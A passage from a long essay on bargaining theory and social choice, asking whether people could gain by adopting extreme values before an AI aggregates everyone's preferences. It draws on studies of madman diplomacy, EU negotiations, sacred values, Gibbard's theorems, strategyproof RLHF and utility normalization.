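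That belief may have been mistaken. When a State Department official looked into it in 1965, he found no record of such an explicit warning. Burr and Kimball (2015) think Mao had more important reasons to stop fighting.

In 1969 Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger tried to frighten North Vietnam and its Soviet backers into concessions. The US Navy practiced laying mines so that Hanoi would expect a blockade of its main port. When this failed, Nixon threatened severe measures unless Hanoi made concessions by 1 November. He then dropped the attack he had planned, partly because of antiwar protests, and secretly put US nuclear forces around the world on alert for over two weeks.

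Moscow showed no concern about Nixon's secret nuclear alert in 1969. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests that the Soviets may not have cared, had too little influence over Hanoi, or not even noticed. It also isn't certain that the alert was meant to make Nixon look mad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that the editors of the official documents found no definitive explanation for it. The political scientist Roseanne McManus, interviewed by Chakraborty in *Is Trump practising the madman theory?*, thinks Nixon didn't act mad consistently enough to convince anyone. The Soviets considered him their favorite American president to work with.

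### Testing the theory on many leaders

McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. Across 62,384 observations, each covering a pair of leaders in a single year, leaders with such a reputation were more likely to be the target of a military threat or attack. The effect was much larger for strong reputations than for slight ones.

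She then examined whether targets responded with military action of their own in 759 disputes. They did so in 42% of them, and were more likely to when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation made no clear difference overall. When challenged, leaders with strong reputations for madness were less likely than other leaders to respond militarily.

One exception supported the theory. In 2020, McManus published a correction after finding a coding error in her measure of relative military strength. In the corrected results, a slight reputation for madness made targets less likely to fight back if the leader's country was clearly the weaker side, with less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities.

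The results on disputes are fragile. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes began with a leader who had a strong reputation for madness, and the harmful effect disappears if the reputation is averaged over five or ten years instead of one. The finding that a reputation for madness doesn't keep attackers away is much more robust.

McManus's explanation is that a madman's threats are believable but his promises aren't, so there is little point in buying off someone who may attack anyway. *Do madman tactics work?*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, summarizes the political scientist Samuel Seitz's similar view that such tactics are ineffective because of problems with signaling, credibility and reassurance. For them to work, other leaders have to notice the madness, believe in it, and trust that giving way will end the matter.

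An AI that read minds accurately and enforced its settlements would remove all three problems, so the main reasons madness fails in diplomacy are weak evidence that extreme values would fail in an AI's bargain.

The kind of madness also matters. McManus distinguishes unpredictability from extremism, which she defines as indifference to the consequences of war. An AI that could already predict everyone's actions would have no reason to fear unpredictability, but extremism would still appear in a person's utility function. In separate case studies of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi, she argued that perceived madness is most useful when a person who otherwise calculates normally has an extreme preference about a particular situation, much as Ana does.

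### What voters think of a madman

Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five survey experiments and found clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research had. Seeming mad gave leaders a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but significantly reduced their support at home. The advantage abroad is less certain than the loss of support at home, because the surveys measured how people react to a described leader rather than how governments behave in a crisis.

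Schwartz argues that unpopularity weakens the threat itself, because foreigners doubt that the leader can keep it up. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* applies this to the American tariffs of 2025. In his first term, Donald Trump had told his trade representative to warn South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". In 2025, several governments offered to lower their trade barriers, and Britain made limited concessions. But after the public and businesses reacted badly, Trump paused the tariffs for 90 days, before he had a single deal.

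Assessments from 2026 are harsher. Drezner, in *It's a Mad, Mad, Mad, Mad, Mad Semi-Vacation*, concludes that the madman gambits of Trump's second term "have largely failed". His main example is the war with Iran, whose government was willing to escalate further and bear more economic pain than Trump expected. Iran also distrusted American offers after being attacked twice during negotiations. Zeitzoff (2026), in *It's a Mad World*, describes Canada walking out of trade talks over what it considered outrageous American demands and announcing retaliatory tariffs despite the likely cost to its own economy.

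These few disputes all involve one president, and some weren't over when the assessments appeared, so they can't establish how often the strategy works. The dispute with Iran does illustrate what the bargaining models predict when two obstinate parties meet, and an AI couldn't remove that problem by reading minds.

### Constraints at home as leverage

A leader who can't concede may get a better deal than one who merely seems unwilling to. Robert Putnam developed this idea in 1988 in his theory of two-level games. Leaders bargain with each other, but they also need approval at home from a parliament, a party or the voters.

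Suppose Ana and Ben lead two countries that share a fishery. Ana would accept 40% or more of the catch for her country, and Ben would accept 30% or more for his. Her share could be anything from 40% to 70%, and splitting the difference would give her 55%. Now suppose her parliament will reject any deal that gives the country less than 60%. The range shrinks to between 60% and 70%, and splitting the difference gives her 65%. If the parliament insists on 75%, the two countries can't reach a deal.

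Putnam used "win-set" to mean the set of agreements that would win approval at home. A smaller win-set can get a leader a better deal, but it can also prevent any deal, so the theory doesn't predict that constrained leaders always gain.

In a 1993 collection of case studies edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, few leaders deliberately tied their own hands, and the tactic rarely worked when they did. Most preferred to keep their freedom to negotiate. Constraints that leaders hadn't chosen seem to have helped more. Hug and König studied the negotiations over the European Union's 1997 Amsterdam Treaty, which every member state had to ratify. They found that governments facing tighter constraints at home were better at keeping unwelcome items out of the treaty, which is a narrower power than getting the items they wanted in.

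Leventoğlu and Tarar modeled in 2005 a negotiation in which both leaders can promise their publics a large share. If breaking that promise would hurt each leader about equally, each does best by making high public demands, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. Leventoğlu and Tarar suggest this as a reason for secret talks. Secrecy would not help people who adopt more extreme values before an AI bargains over them, since the AI would read the values they now held.

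### Extreme positions in the European Union

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws, offers hundreds of disputes to compare. Researchers interviewed insiders about these disputes. For each disputed point, they placed every government's position on a scale, usually from 0 to 100. They could then measure how close the final law came to what each government had wanted.

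Governments whose positions are far from the others' usually get less of what they ask for. Brown (2018) explains that they have difficulty winning support, while governments in the center do better regardless of their bargaining power, which he calls "luck". Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues also found that governments did better in eurozone reforms if their positions were close to the center and to that of the European Commission, which proposes the laws.

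Allies seem to matter more than firmness. Haege, in *Bargaining power in informal decision-making*, finds that a position is more likely to enter the final text if a larger group of governments supports it. And no country seems to have found a reliable way to win. Arregui and Thomson, in *States' bargaining success in the European Union*, compared outcomes before and after the 2004 enlargement and found no clear winners and losers among the member states. Bailer's earlier work found that small states did disproportionately well in agriculture, so size doesn't settle the matter either. (These comparisons are disputed. Golub challenges some of their concepts and methods in *How the European Union does not work*.)

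The distance between a government's stated position and the final law is a poor measure of whether exaggeration pays. Suppose three governments want settings of 20, 50 and 80, and the law ends up at the average, 50. The government that wants 80 misses its goal by 30. If it demands 100 instead, the average rises to about 57. It now misses its real goal by only 23, but someone who took its demand at face value would record a miss of 43 and wrongly conclude that it had done worse.

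A government can also take an extreme position on an issue it cares little about. Lundgren, Tallberg and Wasserfallen (2023) found that member states yielded more to the Commission when they cared less about an issue, depended more on a European solution, or were less attractive as coalition partners. So caring strongly may help a government even though holding an extreme position hurts it. Ana's hatred of compromise, which wins her more land under the Nash solution, is more like caring strongly than like holding an extreme position.

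The voting rule also affects the result. The Council can pass most laws by a qualified majority, meaning a large majority of states representing enough of the population, so the others can outvote an outlier. Under the Nash solution, every party must do at least as well as it would with no deal. A treaty that all governments must ratify, such as Amsterdam, is therefore a better comparison for the Nash solution than an ordinary European law.

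### Offering money for sacred things

In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues looked at how people in the West Bank and Gaza react to offers of money for things they hold sacred. They interviewed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom supported Hamas. Each person heard about a hypothetical peace deal that required their side to give up something central to the conflict. For the settlers this was land, for the refugees the right to return to their former homes, and for the students sovereignty over Jerusalem.

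The researchers randomly varied the deal. One version asked only for the concession in return for peace. A second added a material benefit, such as a large sum of money or the promise of a life free from violence. In a third, the other side also gave up something it considered sacred. The researchers then measured people's anger and their support for violence against the deal.

Almost half the settlers said it was never permissible to give up the land, however great the benefit. In all three groups, people who held such views found the deal less acceptable when it included a material benefit, and they were angrier and more inclined to support violence. People who were willing in principle to make the trade disliked the deal less when it included the benefit. A matching sacrifice by the other side softened even those who considered the issue sacred.

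Atran and colleagues heard something similar from leaders. A senior Hamas official rejected taking money in place of the right of return, but said an Israeli apology would be important as a beginning.

Sacred values therefore work differently from ordinary stubbornness in bargaining. An AI couldn't win these people's agreement by offering spare resources, as it did with Clara, who gave up all her ordinary goods for a laboratory site. It would have to offer them a sacrifice by the other side, and an opponent who held nothing sacred would have no equivalent sacrifice to offer. A utility function could represent such people only if it distinguished between receiving money and receiving it in exchange for Jerusalem.

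The experiment is good evidence about how people respond to different offers, because the researchers assigned the offers at random. It is weaker evidence that they would hold out in a real negotiation. People lose nothing by refusing a hypothetical deal, and in the logging experiment they stuck to their principles mainly when doing so was unlikely to hurt them. The researchers also didn't assign the sacred values at random, so the results don't show whether acquiring one would have made anyone better off.

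### Groups that wreck peace talks

Some hardliners try to prevent a deal altogether. In 1997 Stephen Stedman used the term "spoilers" for leaders and groups who think an emerging peace threatens their power, interests or worldview, and who use violence to undermine it. He divided them into three types. Limited spoilers have narrow aims, greedy spoilers demand more when they see a chance of getting it, and total spoilers want all the power for themselves.

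Whether concessions work depends on the kind of group receiving them. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO wanted money and a recognized political role. It got both, and the peace held for years. In Angola, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi went back to war after losing an election in 1992, and attempts to appease him encouraged him to keep fighting. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge refused to disarm, so the United Nations held elections without them, and the movement gradually fell apart.

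Violence seems able to stop peace agreements from being carried out. Kydd and Walter studied 14 agreements signed between 1988 and 1998. The parties carried out 60% of the agreements that faced no terrorist violence, but only a quarter of those that did. Kydd and Walter argue that extremists succeed by making the other side doubt that the moderates can or will control them. With so few agreements, the gap could partly exist because weak agreements attract more violence.

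A group that can block a deal may still be unable to get a better one. In 2006 Max Abrahms examined 28 terrorist groups and found that they had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy goals. Groups that wanted a particular territory did better than those that wanted to transform a whole society. However, Jakana Thomas found in 2014 that African governments were more likely to negotiate with rebel groups that carried out more terrorist attacks, and offered them more concessions. Both results can be true, because a group may get into talks and win several concessions without coming close to its stated goal.

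Concessions may also leave the most extreme people in charge. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita showed in a 2005 model that when a government makes a deal with a movement's moderates, the moderates leave the fight and the remaining movement becomes more militant. Something similar could happen before an AI bargains if the moderates in Ana's movement settled privately with Ben's side. Her daughter might then grow up only among people who had refused to settle.

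### When nobody can shut out a hardliner

In most of these cases, other people could punish an extreme position by leaving, fighting or making a deal without the hardliners. Suppose a hardliner can win 60% of a budget instead of half, but risks being excluded by the others and getting nothing. The hardliner gains more on average only if that risk is below one in six. The Khmer Rouge faced a much higher risk. If an AI guaranteed everyone a place in the bargain, the risk of exclusion would be zero.

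Even in ordinary politics, the historical record doesn't let us reliably estimate how much a hard line gains. Leaders may act mad because they are already desperate, and governments may hold extreme positions because their circumstances are unusual. Either might have done badly with milder demands too. Comparing similar countries helps, but nobody can assign a fanatical leader to one country and a moderate to a similar one.

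Missing cases bias the record both for and against hard lines. If a threat works so well that the other side concedes before a dispute begins, it won't appear among McManus's 759 disputes. Many uncompromising movements also collapse before any government negotiates with them, so studies of peace talks omit them. Historians are more likely to remember the movements that grew strong enough to win concessions.

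The evidence counts against a general rule that extreme positions win. Leaders who seem mad invite attacks, outliers in the Council struggle to find allies, and terrorist groups rarely achieve their goals. But much of this happens because others distrust hardliners or can reach agreement without them, and these reasons would matter far less if an AI's bargain included everyone.

Before the bargain, Ben's side could respond by hardening its own values or by trying to have the members of Ana's movement left out of the AI's count. The second response would bring back the fight over starting conditions that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

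## How much agreement must be given up to make gaming useless

If an AI has to include hardliners in its bargain, it could still use a rule under which people gain nothing by taking a hard line. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Random dictatorship is an example, because a person could only lose by lying about their favorite outcome.

In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong suspects that every strategyproof bargaining rule is a variant of this. He argues that the more a rule lets people gain from trade, the more a liar can exploit it. He calls retreating to rules that are hard to exploit "the counsel of despair".

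Barzanti and Mastroleo (2013) prove in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* that if two parties know each other's preferences, one of them can manipulate any method that always reaches a Pareto-efficient result. Their proof covers the Nash solution and the method used in the Camp David talks, in which a mediator keeps revising a single draft. With more than two parties, manipulation may require a few of them to act together.

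### Gibbard's theorems

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), covers only voting rules that don't involve chance. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), he showed that adding lotteries helps only a little. A strategyproof rule can let one person's wishes decide, or limit the choice to two fixed options and let people vote. It can also draw lots between rules like these, provided that nobody's answers affect the odds.

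The exact theorem is about rules that take everyone's ranking of a finite list of options and return a probability for each option. The rankings contain no ties, and people may submit any ranking they like. Strategyproof here means that nobody can raise their expected utility with a false ranking, whatever utilities lie behind the true one. Every such rule has the form

$$f(R)=\alpha_1 f_1(R)+\dots+\alpha_t f_t(R)$$

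where $R$ is the set of rankings and the $\alpha$s are fixed probabilities that add up to 1. Each $f_i$ is either unilateral, meaning that only one person's ranking affects it, or duple, meaning that it never selects anything outside a fixed pair of options.

If the rule must also never select an option when everyone prefers some other one, then with three or more options only random dictatorships qualify. The only one that treats people alike gives everyone an equal chance of being the dictator. If the lottery itself must be Pareto-efficient, one person must decide everything.

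Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result beyond rankings. It covers any procedure that has finitely many options, people and possible moves, and that always gives everyone a best move, whatever their utilities and whatever the others do. Asking people to grade the strength of their wishes from 1 to 100 therefore doesn't avoid the result.

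An AI that read exact utilities would have infinitely many possible inputs, and the strategyproof rules for that case have not yet been fully described, according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026). But the economist Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that random dictatorship is again the only possibility if a strategyproof rule must also choose whatever everyone agrees is best. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that once people can be indifferent between options, no version of random dictatorship is both efficient and strategyproof.

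### Why so little survives

The earlier example of Alice, Bob and the valley can illustrate part of the proof. Alice ranks the forest first, then the meadow, the orchard and the town. Suppose she swaps the meadow and the orchard and leaves the rest of her list alone. Under a strategyproof rule, this can only move probability from the meadow to the orchard. If the swap made the forest more likely, Alice would gain by lying if she cared about little except the forest. If it made the forest less likely, someone with the same priorities whose honest list was the swapped one would gain by reversing the swap. The same reasoning applies to the town at the bottom of the list.

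The amount of probability that moves can't depend on where Bob puts the forest or the town. If he swaps the orchard and the town, for instance, the meadow's chance stays the same whether or not Alice has made her own swap, so her swap still takes the same amount from the meadow. Bob can change that amount only by changing how he ranks the meadow against the orchard.

So some of Alice's influence doesn't depend on Bob, and the rest works like a vote between two fixed options. Proving that these pieces add up to a lottery over separate rules takes more work. If the rule must respect unanimous wishes, it can't include votes between fixed pairs either, because everyone's favorite might be a third option.

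### What two people lose

Ana and Ben have to agree on what to do with a hill. She wants an observatory and he wants a vineyard, and neither sees any value in the other's plan. They could also put a telescope among the vines, which would be worth 0.9 to each of them.

Random dictatorship gives each of them an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5, or 0.4 less than the compromise. If ten people each had a different favorite that was worthless to the others, and all valued some compromise at 0.9, random dictatorship would be worth only 0.1 to each of them.

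Other strategyproof rules do better in the hill example. The AI could draw two of the three options at random, let Ana and Ben vote, and toss a coin if they disagreed, which is worth 0.63 to each. But if both wanted the observatory, it would have a one-in-three chance of not being on the ballot, and with a thousand possible futures, any given compromise would be on the ballot only 0.2% of the time. The AI could also build the telescope among the vines whatever anyone said. Nobody can game that rule, but the AI would have to know which option was the good compromise without consulting anyone's preferences.

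Ana and Ben can improve on random dictatorship by agreeing on the compromise before the draw. If the AI lets them bargain, the draw becomes their disagreement point. The compromise gives each of them 0.9, a gain of 0.4 over the draw. The product of their gains is 0.16, and no other outcome or lottery has a higher product, so they settle on the compromise and recover everything they lost under random dictatorship.

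They also have a reason to lie again. If Ana claims that the compromise is worth only 0.5 to her, the Nash solution becomes a lottery with a 22% chance of the observatory and a 78% chance of the compromise. By her real values this is worth 0.92, while Ben's result falls to 0.7. The lower her claim, the more she gets, down to a claim slightly above 0.1, which gives her 0.944 and Ben barely more than 0.5. If Ben exaggerates too and their claims add up to less than 1, a coin toss between the observatory and the vineyard looks better than the compromise, and both are back at 0.5.

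A successful lie gains Ana at most 0.044 and costs Ben up to 0.4. Random dictatorship prevents this by taking 0.4 from both of them, which is a poor trade unless lying is common. An AI that wanted to keep the rule strategyproof would also have to stop them from making a deal of their own, such as a promise that whoever won the draw would choose the compromise. (As a starting point for bargaining, random dictatorship has the further fault of rewarding people who want others harmed.)

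### The same trade-off in training AI

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the chatbot to give the kind they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, points out that these people have a reason to choose strategically once they understand how the developer combines their choices.

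Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues give an example that works like feigned spite in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Suppose Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about friendliness. One answer scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on friendliness. A method that adds up their utilities chooses the first, with a total of 1. But if Ana claims to dislike friendliness as much as she likes brevity, the first answer's total drops to 0.5 and the second wins with 0.75. Her real utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

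A single liar can do almost unlimited damage to one existing method. The liar claims to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody but happens to accompany the answer they want.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if $k$ people give feedback, any strategyproof method, meaning one that completely prevents gaming, can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare. That is half with two people and 1% with a hundred. Their proof uses Gibbard's theorem and a case much like the hill, in which everyone has a different favorite but the same second choice, which they value almost as much. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how much welfare a strategyproof method would usually lose.

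The remedy is approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each person puts on each feature of an answer, then takes the median weight for each feature separately. Someone who is above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the data.

The most a person can gain by lying is then roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons each person makes. Making four times as many comparisons halves this bound. The bound on the loss of welfare has two parts, which grow with $\sqrt{d/k}$ and $k\sqrt{d/n}$, where $k$ is the number of people. Adding people reduces the first part but increases the second. If the number of people doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the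 second part from growing. An AI that could read everyone's weights directly wouldn't need comparisons, and the method would be exactly strategyproof.

These guarantees require each person's utility to be a weighted sum of known features, and the comparisons to cover the whole range of things the model might do. The most restrictive condition is that the model can turn each feature up or down independently of the others. Each feature then becomes a separate vote between two options, which is the kind of choice that Gibbard's theorem allows. The hill example fails this condition because a larger observatory means a smaller vineyard.

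The welfare bound also depends on the median being close to the average in a large group, which is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the middle. But if 51% of people mildly want a feature and 49% hate it, the median opinion is mildly positive while the average is negative.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that an AI can also be strategyproof if it settles each question it might face by a separate vote. But separate votes rule out trades between questions, like the one that benefited both moral theories in the earlier example about killing and charity.

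They also find that ordinary training on pooled feedback can amount to random dictatorship, where the model behaves on average as if it picked a random person for each question and answered as that person would. This happens if people answer without error, the training questions resemble the later ones, and each person supplies the same share of the answers to every question.

In the worst case, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the possible welfare, because a few people may care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for such cases in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and found that random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about what was better but differed in how much they cared. These results are encouraging for ordinary preferences,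 but a population that had spent years hardening its values might be closer to the worst case.

### Settling for less than exact immunity

Strategyproofness is a very strict standard, since a rule fails it if anyone with any preferences could gain anything at all. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, relaxes it by asking for protection only against people with certain utilities. One of his rules chooses an option for certain if all but $k$ people rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. If the three options are worth 1, $x$ and 0 to someone, that person can't game the rule as long as

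$$x \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Even with $k = 1$, the compromise can be worth at most half as much as the favorite. Lederer also proves a limit for people who value their second choice at 0.9, as Ana and Ben do. If a rule is safe from gaming by such people and never selects an option that everyone likes less than another, it can't guarantee more than about an 82% chance to an option that 60% of people rank first. So relaxing the standard this way helps least where compromises are most valuable.

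A different relaxation suits people who like compromise. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, count a lie as successful only if it would benefit everyone who shares the liar's true ranking, however strong their preferences. A rule can meet this weaker standard by choosing whichever option beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, and picking at random from all the options if there isn't one.

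For example, say Carl joins Ana and Ben and wants a chapel on the hill. Each person's favorite is worth almost nothing to the other two, and everyone's second choice is a compromise, which beats each favorite by two votes to one. Depending on how the others rank the rest, Ana may be able to stop the compromise from winning by ranking it last. The AI would then draw from all four options. If the compromise is worth 0.9 to her, the draw is worth only about 0.48, so she has no reason to do this. She gains only if the compromise is worth less than a third. Someone who already despises the compromise can still game this rule, but if Ana likes it, she would lose by adopting more extreme values.

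Not knowing what others want makes lying riskier, but it doesn't always remove the incentive to lie. *Manipulation in Elections with Uncertain Preferences* (McLennan, 2007) considers voters who treat everyone else's preferences as random draws from the same distribution. If a rule treats voters alike, never selects an option that everyone likes less than another, and never rewards lying whatever distribution voters believe in, it must still be random dictatorship. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) avoids this result by assuming that voters can't form very precise beliefs about one another.

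McLennan's theorem also counts every gain, however tiny. When billions of people must share one future, a lone exaggerator's expected gain is so small that hardly anyone would bother. But when the AI divides resources by the Nash formula, a large population doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Capping the gain may help more in that case, as with the earlier limit of doubling one's utility.

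### From false reports to changed values

If an AI can read minds, a theorem about false reports matters only if it also applies to people who change what they want, and part of it does. Under a strategyproof rule, people who judge the result by their old values can't gain by changing their preferences, because the change affects the result in the same way a lie would. Under random dictatorship, for example, if Ana learned to hate the compromise, she would still have an even chance of getting the observatory.

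The negative half of Gibbard's result is harder to apply to changed values. Under any other rule that respects unanimous wishes, someone with some set of preferences could gain by submitting some false ranking. Ana could submit any ranking in a moment, but she may be unable to acquire the preferences that would help her, and trying might take years and make her lose friends. A gain of 0.02 could be enough to make someone lie but not enough to make them change their values, so approximate immunity should protect better against changed values than against lies. Gibbard's rules also use only people's reports, while an AI might know what Ana wanted before she changed. And his theorem measures gains by one fixed set of preferences, so it doesn't settle whether to judge Ana's gain by her old values or her new ones when they disagree.

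Strategyproofness doesn't cover changes to other people's values. Under random dictatorship, each convert to a movement is one more person who would choose the founder's favorite outcome if drawn. In a world of eight billion people, a founder who won over 80 million would gain a 1% chance of deciding the whole future, although nobody had lied to the AI. The recruits would have to rank the founder's favorite outcome above every compromise, but they wouldn't have to be fanatics, because random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel.

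## Changing the bargaining rules so that extremity does not pay

A bargaining rule can discourage people from adopting extreme values even if it isn't strategyproof, as long as they would gain too little to justify the effort. Designers could reduce the gain at several points in the bargain, starting with the scale the AI uses to compare people's wishes.

### Changing the scale

Economists use the name "relative utilitarianism" for range normalization followed by addition. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining preferences. It prevents Nozick's utility monster from dominating the total, because it rescales the monster's 1,000 for the whole budget to 1, the same maximum everyone else has.

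Maximizing the sum of utilities gives people who are easily satisfied less than the Nash solution would. If one person has square-root utility for their share $x$ of a budget and the other has linear utility for the rest, the AI maximizes $\sqrt{x}+(1-x)$ and gives the first person a quarter of the budget, while the Nash solution would give them a third.

The AI could instead use variance normalization, which rescales everyone's utilities so that all have the same variance. A person's variance is the average squared distance of their utilities from their own mean. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively argues that this is the best way to give everyone an equal say. If the AI counts every possible split of the budget equally, the person with square-root utility gets three-eighths of it. So a person still gains by becoming harder to satisfy,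 but gains less than under the other two rules.

Variance normalization can also discourage exaggeration. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by Armstrong, reports that his collaborator Owen Cotton-Barratt showed it to be resistant to lying in some circumstances, when the liar doesn't know what the others want. Armstrong adds that he didn't fully understand the point, but a simple version is easy to work out. Suppose Ana is one person in a huge crowd and has no idea which outcomes are close to winning. Rating an outcome higher makes it slightly more likely to win and every other outcome slightly less likely, by equal amounts. Her expected gain is then proportional to

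$$\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)$$

where the $u_i$ are her real utilities, the $v_i$ are the ones the AI uses, and the bars mark averages.

Suppose there are four outcomes, worth 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to her. Under range normalization, she does best by claiming 1, 1, 0 and 0, which raises the sum by 15%, from 0.52 to 0.6. Under variance normalization, the same claim also increases the variance of her stated values, so the AI scales them down, and her expected gain is 17% lower than if she had been honest. In this setting, no false claim does better for her than honesty, and neither does a real change in her values, judged by her old ones.

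The protection disappears if Ana knows the preferences she is bargaining against. Suppose she and Ben are the only two people, and they rank 100 possible outcomes in opposite orders, with evenly spaced utilities. Ana then comes to care only about her favorite. Her utilities now hardly vary, so the AI magnifies the one remaining difference. On the common scale, her favorite is worth 10 more to her than any other outcome, while Ben's best outcome is worth only 3.4 more to him than his worst. The AI therefore chooses Ana's favorite, which is Ben's worst outcome. Range normalization would have left their two favorites tied.

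In the crowd, the same single-mindedness would have cut her expected gain to about 17% of what she would get by being honest. So variance normalization suits a population of strangers much better than a bargain between two well-informed camps.

Variance normalization also depends on which outcomes the AI lists. Armstrong points out that everyone's variance can change if the AI lists the same option twice, or if it separates options by details nobody cares about, such as the color of the ink in a proposal. Range normalization avoids both problems, but he finds it odd that the worst possible outcome matters so much under it, and he suspects that this invites extortion.

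Suppose people value heaven at 1, an empty future at 0 and hell at −100. Range normalization squeezes the difference between an empty future and heaven into 1/101 of the scale. If someone stopped minding hell, their other preferences would count 101 times as much. A commenter on Armstrong's essay noticed that range normalization gives overwhelming weight to moral theories under which bad outcomes happen not to matter.

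Discarding inefficient outcomes before normalizing, as a reply in Armstrong's earlier thread suggested, removes hell from the scale as long as nobody wants it. But if 1% of people sincerely want hell for everyone else, hell is efficient because it is their favorite outcome. It stays on the majority's scale, while the minority's own torture, which nobody wants, is removed from theirs. With the utilities used earlier for such a minority, the AI would give all the resources to the majority if hell were 100 times as bad as heaven is good, but to the minority if it were 110 times as bad. If inefficient outcomes had not been discarded, the minority would have gained nothing.

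The designers could also bound utility. If the AI treats anything above a billion happy lives as no better than a billion, Clara's one-in-a-million chance of a trillion lives is worth only 1,000 lives to her, and she no longer prefers it to the certainty of 100,000. A floor would similarly work against threats. If hell counted as no worse than −1, a 1% chance of it could no longer cancel out a 99% chance of heaven.

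Both bounds misrepresent people who sincerely hold extreme values. Clara, for example, may really believe that a trillion lives matter more than a billion. The floor is worse, since an AI that used it would conclude that people preferred a gamble with a 51% chance of heaven and a 49% chance of hell to an empty future. Neither bound has much effect on hatred of compromise, which doesn't depend on large numbers.

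Another proposal in the comments on Armstrong's essay is to count a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Ana could then double the weight of all her other wishes by coming to care half as much about money. The commenter who had criticized range normalization saw that theories indifferent to money would be a problem for this proposal, and suggested using a broad basket of resources instead.

If everyone exaggerates, the results may be less lopsided than these examples suggest. *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism* (Sobel, 2001) shows that Sobel's earlier result about equal-income markets and lying also holds, with a technical qualification, for range-normalized sums. Under further conditions, equal-income market outcomes are the only equilibria in which people don't randomize their reports. Liars would then cancel out one another's advantages and end up with something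 close to an equal-income market. But people in the model may report only utilities that increase with more goods, and never at an increasing rate, which excludes risk-loving utilities, hatred of compromise and spite.

### What happens if talks fail

The disagreement point matters at least as much as the scale. The simplest choice is the status quo. Suppose Ana owns 70 of 100 plots of land, Ben owns 10 and nobody owns the remaining 20. With linear utilities, the Nash solution gives them 10 more each, so Ana ends up with 80. She can't improve on that by threatening to leave Ben with nothing, because he keeps his 10 plots if they fail to agree. But people who expected this rule would rush to claim land before the bargain, which would hurt those who started with little.

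If the disagreement point is an equal share of the resources, Ana and Ben get 50 plots each when they fail to agree. Hating compromise then no longer gives Ana leverage. When no deal meant no land, her refusal to accept less than 60% won her 60%, but now Ben can turn her down and keep half. If his utility is linear or he is cautious, he will never accept less than half on average, so she can't average more than half.

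She could even lose by converting. Suppose she doesn't mind a half share that the rules impose on her, but would dislike agreeing to less than 60% as much as she would like getting 60%. The Nash solution is then a lottery that gives her 60% of the land with a probability of two-thirds and nothing otherwise, so her average share is 40%.

Equal shares disadvantage people who need more than others to live equally well. A comment under Arbital's entry also raises the political difficulty that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which could provoke the fight over AI that equal weights are meant to avoid. The commenter asks what a dictator who wanted to be fair should do, and thinks people could justifiably object both to redistributing everything equally and to leaving things as they are.

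An equal share also means little when everyone has to live in the same future. If Ana can use her share to hurt Ben, the disagreement point again contains a threat.

### Paying for the power to hurt

The CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive", builds such threats into the settlement. It applies to games in which people can pay each other, and it gives Ana

$$\frac{T}{2}+\frac{D}{2}$$

where $T$ is the most that she and Ben can earn together. $D$ is how far ahead of him she would finish in a fight in which each tried to maximize their own income minus the other's.

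For example, suppose Ana and Ben each earn $1,000 a month. $T$ is 2,000 and $D$ is 0, so each keeps $1,000. Ana then acquires a machine that could ruin Ben's crop, costing him $1,000 without affecting her own income. If she used it, she would finish $1,000 ahead of him, so $D$ is now 1,000. The CoCo value therefore gives her $1,500 and Ben $500, even if she never uses the machine.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum essay by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, warns that this rule would encourage everyone to invent nastier ways to hurt each other. Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that more options never leave a person worse off. The game of Chicken is a counterexample, since a driver whose car has no steering wheel does better than one who can swerve.

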